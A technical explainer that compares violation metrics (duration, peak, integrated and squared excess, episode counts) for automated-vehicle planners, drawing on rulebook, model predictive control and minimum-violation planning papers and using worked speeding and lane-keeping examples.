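# Measuring how badly a driving rule is violated: duration, peak, accumulated excess and counts

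## What a violation metric is, and one speeding example under five metrics

A violation metric is a function that measures how badly a drive breaks a traffic rule. Its input is a trajectory, the full record of how the vehicle and the road users around it move over a period of time. Its output is a number, which is zero if the vehicle kept the rule throughout and larger for worse violations. Automated vehicles need these numbers because their planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's motion, compares many possible manoeuvres and must pick one even when every one breaks at least one rule. Engineers also use violation metrics to grade drives afterwards, in simulators and on recorded data.

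The definition follows *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy. They define a rule as a function from trajectories to the non-negative numbers, and a "rulebook" as a set of such rules ranked by priority. They write that "any scalar function will do", so two sensible metrics for the same speed limit can rank the same two drives in opposite order. A planner that minimises one metric will drive differently from one that minimises the other.

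### When every option breaks the rule

A car either obeys a speed limit or a solid line, or it does not. This yes-or-no check is enough as long as the planner can find at least one option that complies. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, start from a case where it cannot. A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so the car must either stay stuck behind it or cross a lane boundary. Their planner takes over only after an ordinary planner, and possibly a repair step, has failed to produce a trajectory that obeys all the rules. They say such a trajectory may not exist because other road users break the rules, the rules are too strict for the situation, or the planner has assumed something false.

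If making progress ranks above lane keeping, every option worth considering crosses the line. A yes-or-no lane rule gives each of them the value 1, so the planner has no basis for preferring a short swerve around the obstacle to driving the rest of the street on the wrong side. Censi and colleagues likewise call a speed limit scored 0 or 1 "not very useful in practice", since a designer should expect that the car will sometimes have to break the limit for a greater cause. Their framework has no concept of infeasibility, because the car has to end up in some outcome even when all of them are bad.

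Logicians had already met a related problem in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, where the formula "always p" is false as soon as p fails at one position. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes replacing the single value "false" with four degrees of violation, from failure at finitely many positions to failure at every position. This suits systems that run forever. But a ten-second drive sampled ten times a second has only a hundred positions, so any lapse that ends counts as failure at "finitely many" positions, whether it lasted one sample or ninety.

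"Partly keeping" a rule has no meaning until someone says what to measure. A car that goes slightly over the speed limit for a long time has partly kept it, and so has a car that goes far over it for a moment.

### The excess: how far over, at one instant

Nearly all the metrics in use start from the excess $e(t)$, the amount by which the vehicle breaks the rule at time $t$. The excess is zero whenever the vehicle keeps the rule.

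For a speed limit, the excess is the speed above the limit:

$$e(t) = \max(0,\; v(t) - v_{\text{limit}})$$

For a lane boundary, it is the distance by which the vehicle's body sticks out over the line. If $d_{\text{left}}$ and $d_{\text{right}}$ are the overhangs on the two sides, each zero while that side is inside the lane, then

$$e(t) = d_{\text{left}}(t) + d_{\text{right}}(t)$$

For clearance, the excess is a shortfall, the number of metres missing from the required gap:

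$$e(t) = \max(0,\; d_{\text{required}}(t) - d(t))$$

The required gap can depend on speed. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a paper on planning with ranked rules, defines the required gap to a pedestrian as a fixed distance plus a term proportional to the car's speed. Suppose the gap is 1 metre plus 0.1 metres for each metre per second. A car that passes 1.5 metres from a pedestrian is then half a metre too close at 10 m/s, but meets the requirement exactly at 5 m/s. The car can therefore eliminate the violation by slowing down, without moving sideways.

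The size of a violation also depends on the points between which distance is measured. The 2021 paper measures the gap between the outlines of the car and the pedestrian. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) use the straight-line distance between vehicle centres for their headway rule, a deliberate simplification. A vehicle directly alongside in the next lane can then count as a headway violation.

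### From a curve to a number

The excess is a curve over time, but a planner needs one number per rule. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) score the violation at each instant, then aggregate the scores over the whole trajectory using a maximum, an integral or a more general norm. They add a further step when a rule concerns several pedestrians or vehicles at once. The basic aggregates for a trajectory from time 0 to $T$ are these.

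- Duration is the total time during which the excess is above zero: $D = \int_0^T \mathbf{1}[e(t) > 0]\,dt$, where the bracketed term equals 1 while the car breaks the rule and 0 otherwise.
- The count of violating instants is the same idea for sampled data. If the samples lie $\Delta t$ apart, $N$ is the number of samples $t_k$ with $e(t_k) > 0$, and $N\,\Delta t$ approximates the duration.
- The peak is the largest excess at any instant: $P = \max_t e(t)$.
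- Integrated excess is the area under the curve: $I = \int_0^T e(t)\,dt$.
- Squared excess is $S = \int_0^T e(t)^2\,dt$, which weights large violations more than proportionally.
- The number of episodes, $E$, counts unbroken stretches of violation, each running from the moment the car breaks the rule until it keeps it again. In sampled data it is the number of samples in violation whose predecessor was not.

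*FixDrive* (2025), a system for repairing the behaviour of automated vehicles, uses a peak metric. In its example, the limit is 60 km/h and a drive scores −30. The score is the smallest value of "60 minus speed" over the whole drive, so the car's top speed was 90 km/h. The score does not show how long the car stayed at that speed. Once the car has reached 90 km/h, any more speeding at or below 90 leaves the score unchanged. Halder and colleagues point to the same weakness in lane keeping, where two swerves that reach equally far over the line get equal peaks even though only one ends back in the lane.

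### Three speeding cars

Suppose three cars drive on the same road. Car A goes 5 km/h over the limit for 20 seconds. Car B goes 30 km/h over for 3 seconds. Car C goes 10 km/h over in four separate 2-second bursts. To keep the arithmetic simple, each car reaches its excess speed and drops back instantly.

| | Duration (s) | Peak (km/h) | Integrated excess (km/h·s) | Squared excess ((km/h)²·s) | Episodes |
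|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 20 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 1 |
| Car B | 3 | 30 | 90 | 2,700 | 1 |
| Car C | 8 | 10 | 80 | 800 | 4 |
| Least bad | B | A | C | A | A and B tie |

Each car is best or tied for best under at least one metric. A planner choosing among these three drives would pick the fastest car if it minimised duration and the slowest if it minimised the peak. Squared excess agrees with the peak here, with B scoring more than five times as much as A although its violation lasts less than a sixth as long. C has the lowest integrated excess but the most episodes.

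Integrated overspeed, unlike the other columns, has a physical meaning. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so the integrated excess is the extra distance the car gains over driving at the limit for the same time. This is 27.8 metres for A, 25 for B and 22.2 for C. At the 50 km/h limit, a car would take 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 seconds to cover those distances.

Integrated excess is therefore the same for every way of gaining a given distance by speeding. Suppose a car wants to gain 25 metres, perhaps to finish an overtaking manoeuvre. It can do so in 3 seconds at 30 km/h over the limit, as B does, or in 18 seconds at 5 km/h over, and both score 90 km/h·s. Integrated excess thus sets a fixed penalty per metre gained, whatever the speed. If the planner's reward for a metre of progress exceeds that penalty, more speeding always improves its total score, until some other rule or the engine limits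 it. The fast version has the shorter duration, but the slow version has the lower squared excess (450 against 2,700) and the lower peak (5 km/h against 30).

For lane keeping, the area under the curve is in metre-seconds, so it can't be read as a distance. It also depends on speed. A car that runs half a metre over the line along 40 metres of road spends 4 seconds there at 10 m/s and 8 seconds at 5 m/s. The path is the same, but the slower car has twice the duration and twice the integrated excess. Driving faster while over the line therefore lowers both metrics, which may not be what the designer intended for a car passing a broken-down vehicle.

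### One family behind most of the metrics

Duration, integrated excess, squared excess and the peak all belong to one family with a single dial, the exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \int_0^T e(t)^p\,dt$$

At $p = 1$ this is the integrated excess, and at $p = 2$ the squared excess. As $p$ shrinks towards 0, every positive number raised to the power $p$ approaches 1, while zero stays zero, so the integral approaches the time during which the excess is positive. For the three cars, $p = 0.1$ gives 23.5, 4.2 and 10.1, close to the durations of 20, 3 and 8 seconds.

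The same limit appears in control engineering, in the problem of keeping a machine's input at zero for as much of the time as possible. *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) minimises the length of time the input is nonzero, and notes that this quantity is not a true norm because doubling the input leaves it unchanged. Applied to speeding, this means that driving 60 km/h over the speed limit counts the same as driving 30 km/h over for the same length of time. A follow-up, *Maximum Hands-off Control without Normality Assumption* (2015), proves a result about the limit by separating the times when the signal is at most 1, where its $p$-th power rises as $p$ falls, from the times when it is larger, where the power falls. The integral over each set of times converges. The paper also shows that minimising the integral at $p = 1$ does not always minimise the time the input is nonzero, even in a system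 as simple as a double integrator, where the input is an acceleration and the output a position.

As $p$ grows, the $p$-th root $M_p^{1/p}$ tends to the peak, because the largest values outweigh the rest. At $p = 10$ it equals 6.7 for A, 33.5 for B and 12.3 for C, against peaks of 5, 30 and 10. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024) use this property in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*. They replace the maximum, whose kinks cause problems for gradient-based optimisers, with a generalised mean, which is the ordinary average at $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ increases.

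The exponent $p$ sets how the size of the excess trades off against its duration. If a car doubles its excess, it must halve the time to keep the same score at $p = 1$, and cut it to a quarter at $p = 2$. Near $p = 0$ it need hardly cut the time at all. Of the three cars, B has the lowest score for every $p$ below about 0.89, C between 0.89 and about 1.32, and A above that. C's range is narrow, so a designer who picked 1.5 instead of 1 for numerical convenience would select A instead of C.

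Convenience plays a part in the choice of metric. Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of them at the truck automation company Torc Robotics, built a planner that allows each rule a "slack", an amount by which the trajectory may exceed the rule, and penalizes the square of that slack at every time step. With a linear penalty and a large enough weight, the planner would meet the constraints exactly whenever possible. With a squared penalty, very small violations add almost nothing, or in their words "small violations become asymptotically free", and even their top-priority safety constraints settle just below full compliance. They chose the square anyway because it made the solver markedly more reliable over 28,131 runs. In the speeding example, going from 0 to 1 km/h over the limit for one second adds 1 to the squared excess, while going from 30 to 31 adds 61, so a planner that gains anything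 from speed will almost always go slightly over the limit.

The episode count does not belong to the family. The integral of $e^p$ depends only on how long the car spends at each level of excess, so four bursts of 2 seconds and one burst of 8 seconds at the same excess give the same value for every $p$. Only the episode count shows that car C returned to the limit and then exceeded it again three times.

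### Sampling, scaling, tolerance and priority

Software evaluates these formulas on samples, so the results depend on the time step between them. Hajieghrary and colleagues use steps of 0.1 seconds, while Halder and colleagues use 0.2 seconds in their traffic experiments. Car A has 200 violating instants at the finer step and 100 at the coarser one, so a penalty weight tuned for one planner is wrong by a factor of two for the other unless the count is multiplied by the step length. Peaks and episodes can also be missed, because a violation can begin and end between two samples. Xiao and colleagues state that their planner does not check what happens in these intervals. Noise affects episode counts especially, since a car hovering around the limit may produce a dozen episodes in a few seconds.

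Normalising a score means dividing it by something, commonly its largest possible value, to make it comparable with other scores. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* divides overspeed by the highest speed the vehicle can reach, so a steady 10 km/h over the limit scores 0.05 for a car capable of 200 km/h. Dividing by 50 km/h would have given 0.2. The choice of divisor doesn't affect the ranking of cars A, B and C, but it matters when speeding is compared with violations of other rules. In the scheme of Xiao and colleagues, for example, the larger violation score counts among rules of equal priority. If the lane-keeping score were 0.1, speeding would be the lesser violation with a divisor of 200 km/h and the greater with 50 km/h.

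The other common divisor is the length of the trajectory, which turns a total into an average, so compliant driving dilutes the violation. The root of B's time-averaged squared excess is 9.5 km/h if the whole drive lasts 30 seconds and 3.0 km/h if it lasts 300. The peak is unaffected. Dilution does no harm within one planning cycle, because all the candidates cover the same few seconds, but it can distort a comparison between drives of unequal length. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) measured rule-breaking in recorded traffic. It tried dividing by the full recording time and by only the time during which the rule applied, and found the latter more expressive. A vehicle that never has to merge gives little evidence of how well it follows a merging rule.

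A tolerance is an excess, or a length of time in violation, below which a metric records nothing. With a tolerance of 6 km/h, car A has a clean record. The integrated excess stays at 90 for B and 80 for C if the metric counts the full amount once a car passes the tolerance, and drops to 72 and 32 if it counts only the part above the tolerance. A tolerance in time ignores any amount of speeding done in short enough bursts. If violations shorter than 2.5 seconds do not count, car C has a clean record because none of its bursts lasts that long, even though they add up to 8 seconds.

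Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands. They argue that 0.5 and 1 km/h over the limit are practically the same offence, while 10 km/h over is much more serious. Even the smallest violation falls in a band above zero, so none is ignored, but two violations in the same band are treated as equal.

They want bands because of how they combine rules. Lexicographic order compares two trajectories on the most important rule first and looks at the next rule only if they tie, much as a dictionary sorts by the second letter only when the first letters match. Censi and colleagues note that a rulebook gives exactly this order when its rules form a single ranked line. With a weighted sum, even one with very unequal weights, a lower-priority rule can still prevail. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that in their planner a large enough benefit on a low-priority rule can outweigh a violation of a higher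 one. Lexicographic order never allows this, so a tiny difference on the first rule can override a huge one on the second. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower is better. The first wins because it is 0.001 lower on the first rule, even though it is 98 higher on the second.

The metric chosen for a high-priority rule therefore also determines how often lower rules affect the choice, because finely graded metrics almost never produce ties. Suppose the speed limit comes first and passenger comfort second. Under integrated excess, car C beats B with 80 km/h·s against 90, so comfort plays no part, even though C speeds up and slows down four times. Under the episode count, A and B tie and comfort decides between them, presumably in favour of the car that does not have to slow down by 30 km/h. If a designer sorts integrated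 excess into bands 25 km/h·s wide, all three cars fall in the band from 75 to 100, and comfort alone decides among them.

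## Rulebooks and the speed limit: time over the limit or size of the excess

In their rulebook paper, Censi and colleagues describe how nuTonomy, by then part of the car-parts company Aptiv, specified the behaviour of its self-driving cars. The company's production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering every traffic rule in Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200, sorted into a dozen or so priority groups with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. Each rule needs a formula for how badly it is broken. They advise designers to choose the formula with particular attention to what the car should do when it has to break the rule. Their first example is a speed limit of 45 km/h.

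### Three formulas for one limit

The simplest formula is the yes-or-no check that they consider of little practical use, 0 if the car always stays below 45 km/h and 1 otherwise. A better one, in their view, is the time the car spends above the limit, which is the duration $D$. They then offer an alternative that also takes account of how fast the car went:

$$r'(x) = D \times (v_{\max} - 45\ \text{km/h})$$

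The paper does not define $v_{\max}$. It probably means the car's top speed during the trajectory, in which case the bracket is the peak $P$ and the whole score is $D \times P$.

Under the duration formula, they expect the car to stay below the limit if it can and otherwise to "minimize the time spent violating the limit". They make no prediction for the product.

They also did not test any of the three. Their planning experiments, for a Renault Zoe, covered collisions, overtaking a parked vehicle and changing lanes near an intersection. The formulas varied by rule. For clearance to the parked vehicle, they used the shortfall at the closest point, which is a peak. They scored the lane rule as 0 or 1, and for a rule on the car's heading they summed the deviation over the whole trajectory. Motional, nuTonomy's successor, later published other formulas for its own rules.

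### One kilometre in 70 seconds

Suppose a car must cover 1,000 metres in 70 seconds on a road with this 45 km/h limit, and the deadline ranks above the limit. If the limit ranked first, the car would drive at 45 km/h and arrive ten seconds late under any of the three formulas. At 45 km/h, or 12.5 m/s, it covers only 875 metres in 70 seconds, so it must make up the other 125 metres by speeding. This is an integrated excess of 450 km/h·s.

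If we ignore acceleration and assume the car drives at exactly 45 km/h whenever it is not speeding, it can drive at 51.4 km/h for the full 70 seconds, at 90 km/h for 10 seconds, or at 135 km/h for 5 seconds.

| | 51.4 km/h for 70 s | 90 km/h for 10 s | 135 km/h for 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration (s) | 70 | 10 | 5 |
| Peak (km/h) | 6.4 | 45 | 90 |
| Duration × peak (km/h·s) | 450 | 450 | 450 |
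| Integrated excess (km/h·s) | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Squared excess ((km/h)²·s) | 2,893 | 20,250 | 40,500 |

Under the 0/1 penalty all three drives tie, so the lower-ranked rules determine which is best. If the next rule rewards progress, the car should drive the whole kilometre as fast as it can, because after the first moment above 45 km/h extra speed adds nothing to the penalty.

Here, a planner that minimises the time over the limit will drive as fast as the car can go. Doubling the excess speed halves the time needed to gain 125 metres, so going faster always improves the score and no speed is optimal. At 225 km/h, the violation would last 2.5 seconds. Censi and colleagues were right about what the duration formula does, but this result is hard to reconcile with the next example in their paper, which scores an unavoidable collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the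 body, because a car has about three times as much kinetic energy at 90 km/h as at 51.4 km/h.

Peak and squared excess are both lower for the steady 51.4 km/h drive. Integrated excess is the same across the drives, as it is for any fixed gain, and so is the paper's product.

Acceleration puts a ceiling on the sprint, though a high one. Suppose the car speeds up and brakes at a constant rate $a$ and must be back at 45 km/h by the end. To gain a distance $G$ with a peak excess $P$, it spends

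$$D = \frac{G}{P} + \frac{P}{a}$$

seconds above the limit. The first term shrinks as the peak rises, but the second grows because the car needs longer to reach that speed and come back down. With $a$ at 2 m/s², the shortest violation lasts 15.8 seconds. The car accelerates to 102 km/h and brakes immediately. A sprint that levels off at 90 km/h takes only 0.4 seconds longer, yet in a strict priority order those 0.4 seconds outweigh every comfort rule further down.

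### When a penalty spreads the violation out

The pattern in the table holds for far more penalties than these. Let $\varphi(e)$ be the penalty per second at excess $e$, with no penalty at zero. A car that holds a constant excess $E$ until it has gained $G$ needs $G/E$ seconds, so its total penalty is

$$\frac{G}{E}\,\varphi(E) = G\,\frac{\varphi(E)}{E}$$

Since $G$ is fixed, only the penalty per metre gained, $\varphi(E)/E$, matters. If the penalty grows faster than in proportion to the excess, this ratio rises with speed, and the car minimises its total penalty by exceeding the limit as little as possible for as long as possible. If the penalty grows more slowly, the ratio falls, and the car does best to drive as fast as possible for as short a time as possible. If the penalty is exactly proportional to the excess, the total is the same at every speed. For the family $e^p$ from the previous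 section, the total is $G E^{p-1}$, so these three cases correspond to $p > 1$, $p < 1$ and $p = 1$.

That argument compares only constant speeds, but it extends to any speed profile if we consider shifting speed from one second to another. Suppose a car spends one second at 45 km/h over the limit and another exactly at the limit, and we shift 1 km/h from the fast second to the slow one. The car still covers the same distance. The sum of squared excesses falls from 2,025 to 1,937, and further shifts keep lowering it until the two speeds are equal. With square roots ($p = 0.5$), the sum rises from 6.7 to 7.6, so the planner should instead concentrate the excess in fewer seconds. The plain sum stays at 45 either way.

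Minimizing a convex penalty (one whose curve bends upwards) spreads a fixed gain in distance evenly over the available time, while minimizing a concave one concentrates the gain at the highest speed the car can reach. Duration, which the family approaches as $p$ shrinks to 0, is the extreme case of concentration. This result assumes a fixed gain, but a planner that weighs the penalty against a reward for progress, as learning agents usually do, also chooses how much distance to gain.

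A tolerance can produce a curve of neither shape, depending on how the metric counts the excess. If a metric ignores the first 6 km/h over the limit and counts only the part above it, the curve is convex, and the steady drive scores 30 km/h·s while the sprint to 90 km/h scores 390. If it instead counts the full excess once the car is more than 6 km/h over, the steady drive, at 6.4 km/h over, scores the whole 450. The planner can cut that to 35 by cruising at 51 km/h, which adds nothing to the score and gains almost all the extra distance, and making up the rest in about 0.8 seconds at 90 km/h. Faster bursts score even lower. A tolerance for trivial speeding can therefore make a burst of serious speeding worthwhile.

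### Every second charged at the top speed

The product of duration and peak equals the integrated excess in the table only because each car there holds a constant speed while over the limit. If the excess varies, the product is always larger, since it treats every second of violation as if the excess were at its peak.

If a car drives 1 km/h over the limit for 60 seconds and 40 km/h over for 1 second, its integrated excess is 60 + 40 = 100 km/h·s, and the product of its violation time and peak excess is 61 × 40 = 2,440 km/h·s. A car that drives 40 km/h over for all 61 seconds has the same product, although it gains over 24 times as much distance. So once a trajectory contains one second at 40 km/h over, the planner can raise every other violating second to the same speed without increasing the product.

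The formula also inflates the penalty for small violations when there is a burst of speeding. Each second at 1 km/h over adds 40 km/h·s to the score here, but would add only 1 without the burst. Noise has a similar effect. If a car is 1 km/h over for a minute and one faulty reading shows 10, its score rises from 60 to 600.

Dividing the drive changes the result too. Scored separately, the gentle minute and the fast second have products of 60 and 40, which sum to 100. Scored together, their product is 2,440. Duration and integrated excess, however, add up correctly over consecutive stretches. The division matters because a planner usually plans only a few seconds ahead and then replans, so a peak that has already passed no longer affects the plan, but it still counts when an engineer grades the whole drive afterwards.

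The product of duration and peak never ranks a drive ahead of another that has both a shorter duration and a lower peak. With realistic acceleration, it also breaks the tie in the deadline problem in favor of the safer drive. At 2 m/s², the sprint to 90 km/h scores 731, because the car is also over the limit while speeding up and slowing down, and the nearly steady drive scores 456. Integrated excess stays at 450 for both.

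### Size against duration in process control

Chemical engineers had met the same conflict two decades earlier. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of a process to predict how it will behave over the coming period, computes the best sequence of inputs, applies the first one and then repeats the calculation. The planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues works this way too. Some limits on a chemical process are physical. Afonso and Galvão, in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, give the example of a valve, which cannot open more than 100%. Operators set other limits, such as the temperature range that favours a desired reaction, and after a disturbance the controller may be unable to stay within them.

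*Feasibility Issues in Linear Model Predictive Control* (Scokaert and Rawlings, 1999) studies what a controller should do when it cannot avoid a violation. Rawlings (1999) explains in *Tutorial* that in many plants the controller can minimise the size and duration of a violation together. In others, called nonminimum-phase, it can make the violation smaller only by making it last much longer. His example compares two controllers recovering from the same starting point. The one that minimises duration produces a large peak, and the one that minimises the peak stays in violation for a long time. He attributes this tradeoff to the plant itself and says that no controller design can avoid it.

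A common feature of such plants is an inverse response, in which the output first moves the wrong way. A small made-up process shows why this sets size against duration. At each step $k$ the controller chooses a setting $z_k$, and the output is

$$y_k = 2z_{k-1} - z_k$$

If the setting stays constant, the output equals it. Lowering the setting raises the output at first, then lowers it. Suppose the limit on the output is 1 and a disturbance has left both the setting and the output at 1.5. To keep the output within the limit permanently, the controller must lower the setting to 1, and each cut raises the output further for one step.

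If it makes the whole cut at once, the output jumps to $2 \times 1.5 - 1 = 2$ and is back at 1 on the next step. That is the shortest violation possible, and its excess of 1 is twice the original 0.5. Smaller cuts give a lower peak but take longer. Writing $e_k$ for the excess at step $k$, any plan that just brings the setting down to 1 satisfies

$$\frac{e_1}{2} + \frac{e_2}{4} + \frac{e_3}{8} + \dots = 0.5$$

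The speeding car's excess had to total 450 km/h·s, with every second counting equally. Here, early excess counts for more because a gap between the setting and the limit doubles at each step unless the controller closes it.

| Plan | Excess at successive steps | Steps in violation | Peak | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest violation | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowest peak with recovery in four steps | 0.53, 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 | 4 | 0.53 | 2.13 | 1.14 |
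| Lowest sum of squares | 0.75, 0.38, 0.19, 0.09, … | no end | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Lowest sum of squares plus sum | 0.9, 0.2 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

The plain sum was the same for all of the speeding car's options, but here it is lowest for the shortest violation. Minimising the sum of squares gives a result between the extremes, in which the violation peaks at 0.75 and then gets steadily smaller.

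Afonso and Galvão describe a minimal-time method that first drops the operating limits and finds when the process would return within them anyway. It then moves the deadline for compliance earlier, one step at a time, until no solution exists, and keeps the last plan that worked. Nothing in this procedure restrains the peak. Scokaert and Rawlings added the peak as a secondary objective, to choose among plans with the same shortest duration. This lexicographic order removes needlessly large peaks, but it would not slow the sprinting car, because only the fastest sprint achieves the shortest duration and there are no other plans left to compare by peak.

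Penalising only the peak also has drawbacks. *Robust Output-Feedback MPC with Soft State Constraints* reports Scokaert and Rawlings's finding that it can perform poorly and be difficult to tune, especially for nonminimum-phase systems. The made-up process suggests one reason. The four-step plan in the table would comply from the fifth step, but the controller applies only the first input before planning again, and each new plan again allows four steps of violation. The setting's distance from the limit therefore shrinks by only about 7% per step, and half of it remains after ten steps. The plan with the lowest sum of squares avoids this problem because a controller that replans at every step continues along it.

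Hovd and Braatz (2004), in *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights*, later reduced the problem by varying the penalty's weight over the prediction period. On two nonminimum-phase plants, this made the predicted behaviour match the controller's actual behaviour and reduced the violations. The improvement was largest for penalties on the worst violation.

The compromise that Scokaert and Rawlings proposed is a soft constraint. The controller may exceed the limit, but pays for the square of the excess at every step, added up over time, and optionally for the excess itself as well:

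$$\sum_k \left( s\,e_k + S\,e_k^2 \right)$$

As with the linear penalties in the previous section, a large enough weight $s$ makes the controller comply whenever it can, and it also shortens the tail. With both weights at 1, the made-up process is back within its limit after two steps (last row of the table).

A soft constraint recovers more slowly than the minimal-time method. Afonso and Galvão simulated both on a double integrator, which can represent a frictionless vehicle controlled through its acceleration. The vehicle started at rest at position 1.5, outside a permitted range of −0.5 to 0.5. The minimal-time controller brought it within all the limits sooner than the soft constraint did. Lowering the penalty weights made the soft-constrained controller behave more like one with no limits on position or speed.

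For a given starting point, Rawlings plots the smallest peak attainable for each duration and lets the user decide where on that curve the plant should operate. The deadline problem also has such a curve, running from 70 seconds at 6.4 km/h over the limit to the fastest sprint the car can manage. Minimizing squared excess gives the slow end of this curve rather than a compromise, while minimizing duration gives the fast end.

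A designer who wants something in between can combine the two measures, because the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be merged into a weighted sum. For example, the penalty for each second above the limit could be 225 plus the square of the excess $E$ in km/h. The penalty per unit of distance gained is then $225/E + E$, which is lowest at $E = 15$. The best plan is to drive at 60 km/h for 30 seconds, which scores 13,500, against 18,643 for the steady drive and 22,500 for the sprint to 90 km/h. The preferred excess is the square root of the constant, so a designer who prefers 55 km/h for 45 seconds can lower the constant from 225 to 100.

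## Minimum-violation planning: counting and timing the violating states

The process controllers could penalise a measurable excess, but a formula in linear temporal logic, such as "always in the right lane", is either true or false of a whole drive. Two related papers gave these formulas a degree of violation by measuring how much of a drive one would have to cut out for the rest to obey the rule. Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, did this for simplified, discrete models of robots. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended the method to a car in continuous motion. They called their metric the "level of unsafety".

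### Deleting the part that breaks the rule

The calculation starts by reducing the trajectory to labels. A label lists which of a few statements, such as "in the right lane" or "on the sidewalk", are true at a given moment. The label changes only when one of these statements becomes true or false, so a whole drive becomes a short list of labels and durations, for example 10 seconds in the right lane, 4 in the left and 6 in the right.

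The next step is to find a set of stretches whose deletion leaves a sequence that obeys the rule. Often several sets would do, and the cheapest one counts. If stretch $i$ lasts $d_i$ seconds and the rule has priority weight $w$, the level of unsafety is

$$\lambda = \min_{I} \sum_{i \in I} w\, d_i$$

where $I$ ranges over all the sets that work. For "always in the right lane", only the left-lane stretch has to go, so with a weight of 1 the drive scores 4. Levels for rules of the same importance are added together, and lexicographic order applies between the importance classes.

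Trying every possible deletion would be slow, so Reyes Castro and colleagues calculate the level of unsafety with a weighted automaton. A finite automaton is a machine that reads labels in order and moves between a few internal states. The one for a lane rule needs a single state, with a move for every permitted pair of successive labels and none for a forbidden pair, so it rejects a drive at the first violation. They add the missing moves, each with a penalty equal to the rule's weight, and give the original moves a penalty of zero. The automaton then accepts every drive, and the smallest total penalty among all paths for a drive equals its level of unsafety.

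The planner samples vehicle positions and headings at random and connects them by short drivable motions. For each rule a motion breaks, it incurs that rule's penalty multiplied by the motion's duration, and the best drive is the path through this network with the lowest total penalty. Travel time matters only between paths with the same level of unsafety. A motion may change label at most once, so the planner doesn't miss violations between two samples.

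### Two crossings against 17 units of wrong-way driving

The resulting algorithm, MVRRT*, converges to the best possible drive as it adds more samples. Reyes Castro and colleagues simulated a car moving at constant speed. Staying off the sidewalk was the most important rule, followed by not crossing a solid centre line. The third class combined two rules, with a penalty of 1 per unit of time for driving in the wrong direction and 10 per crossing of a dotted centre line, however long the crossing took.

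With no rules, the car took the shortest route, which used the sidewalk. With the sidewalk and direction rules, it passed two obstacles and returned to its own lane between them, for a level of unsafety of 46.4. Adding a penalty for crossing the dotted line made the car stay in the oncoming lane until it had passed both obstacles. With that penalty included, the new route's level of unsafety was 84.1, compared with 87.4 for the old route.

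Returning to the right lane between the obstacles takes two extra crossings, which add 20 to the violation score, so it lowers the score only if it saves more than 20 time units of wrong-way driving. Based on the two scores, it would have saved about 17, so the planner drove that much longer in the oncoming lane to avoid crossing a dotted line twice. The weight of 10 per crossing was meant to prevent frequent lane switching when obstacles are close together, and it did, but with a weight of 8 the planner would have returned to the right lane.

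In another test, the algorithm found a drive with a level of (0, 0, 28.3) for the three classes after one minute of computation, and one with a level of (0, 0, 1.6) after two minutes. The second route was much longer, but the car broke the direction rule only slightly, while turning into the lane. Where the centre line was solid, an early solution crossed it twice and scored (0, 2, 48.1), and a later one crossed it once and scored (0, 1, 25.17). The team also ran the algorithm on a golf cart in Singapore. The cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned.

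The simulated car drove at a fixed speed, so its time in violation was proportional to the distance it drove in violation. These tests therefore couldn't show whether the planner would speed up to shorten a violation.

### A shallow swerve and a deep one

Suppose a car can pass a parked vehicle either by running 0.3 metres over the centre line for 6 seconds or by running 1.5 metres over it for 4 seconds.

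| | 0.3 m for 6 s | 1.5 m for 4 s | Less bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 6 | 4 | Deep swerve |
| Violating instants, 0.1 s step | 60 | 40 | Deep swerve |
| Violating instants, 0.2 s step | 30 | 20 | Deep swerve |
| Episodes | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Line crossings | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Peak (m) | 0.3 | 1.5 | Shallow swerve |
| Integrated excess (m·s) | 1.8 | 6.0 | Shallow swerve |

The deep swerve has the lower level of unsafety, even though it puts most of the car in the oncoming lane. The swerve's depth is lost at the first step, because the label records only that the car is outside its lane.

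The score also depends on which part of the car the label describes. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues, 2020) counts a car as in its lane only if its whole outline is, which gives the durations in the table. The 2013 planner appears to use a single reference point. If that point lies on the centreline of a car 1.8 metres wide, it stays 0.6 metres inside the lane during the shallow swerve, so the swerve scores zero and the planner chooses it. A label based on that point lets the car extend over the lane boundary by up to half its width before a violation is counted.

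The sampling step changes the number of violating instants but not the choice between these two swerves. It can change the choice if the planner also penalizes each crossing. Suppose each violating instant adds 1 to the penalty and each crossing adds 10, and the car could return to its lane for 3 seconds between two parked vehicles. Returning adds 20 to the penalty because it requires two more crossings. With a step of 0.1 seconds, it also removes 30 violating instants, so the car returns. With a step of 0.2 seconds, it removes only 15, so the car stays out.

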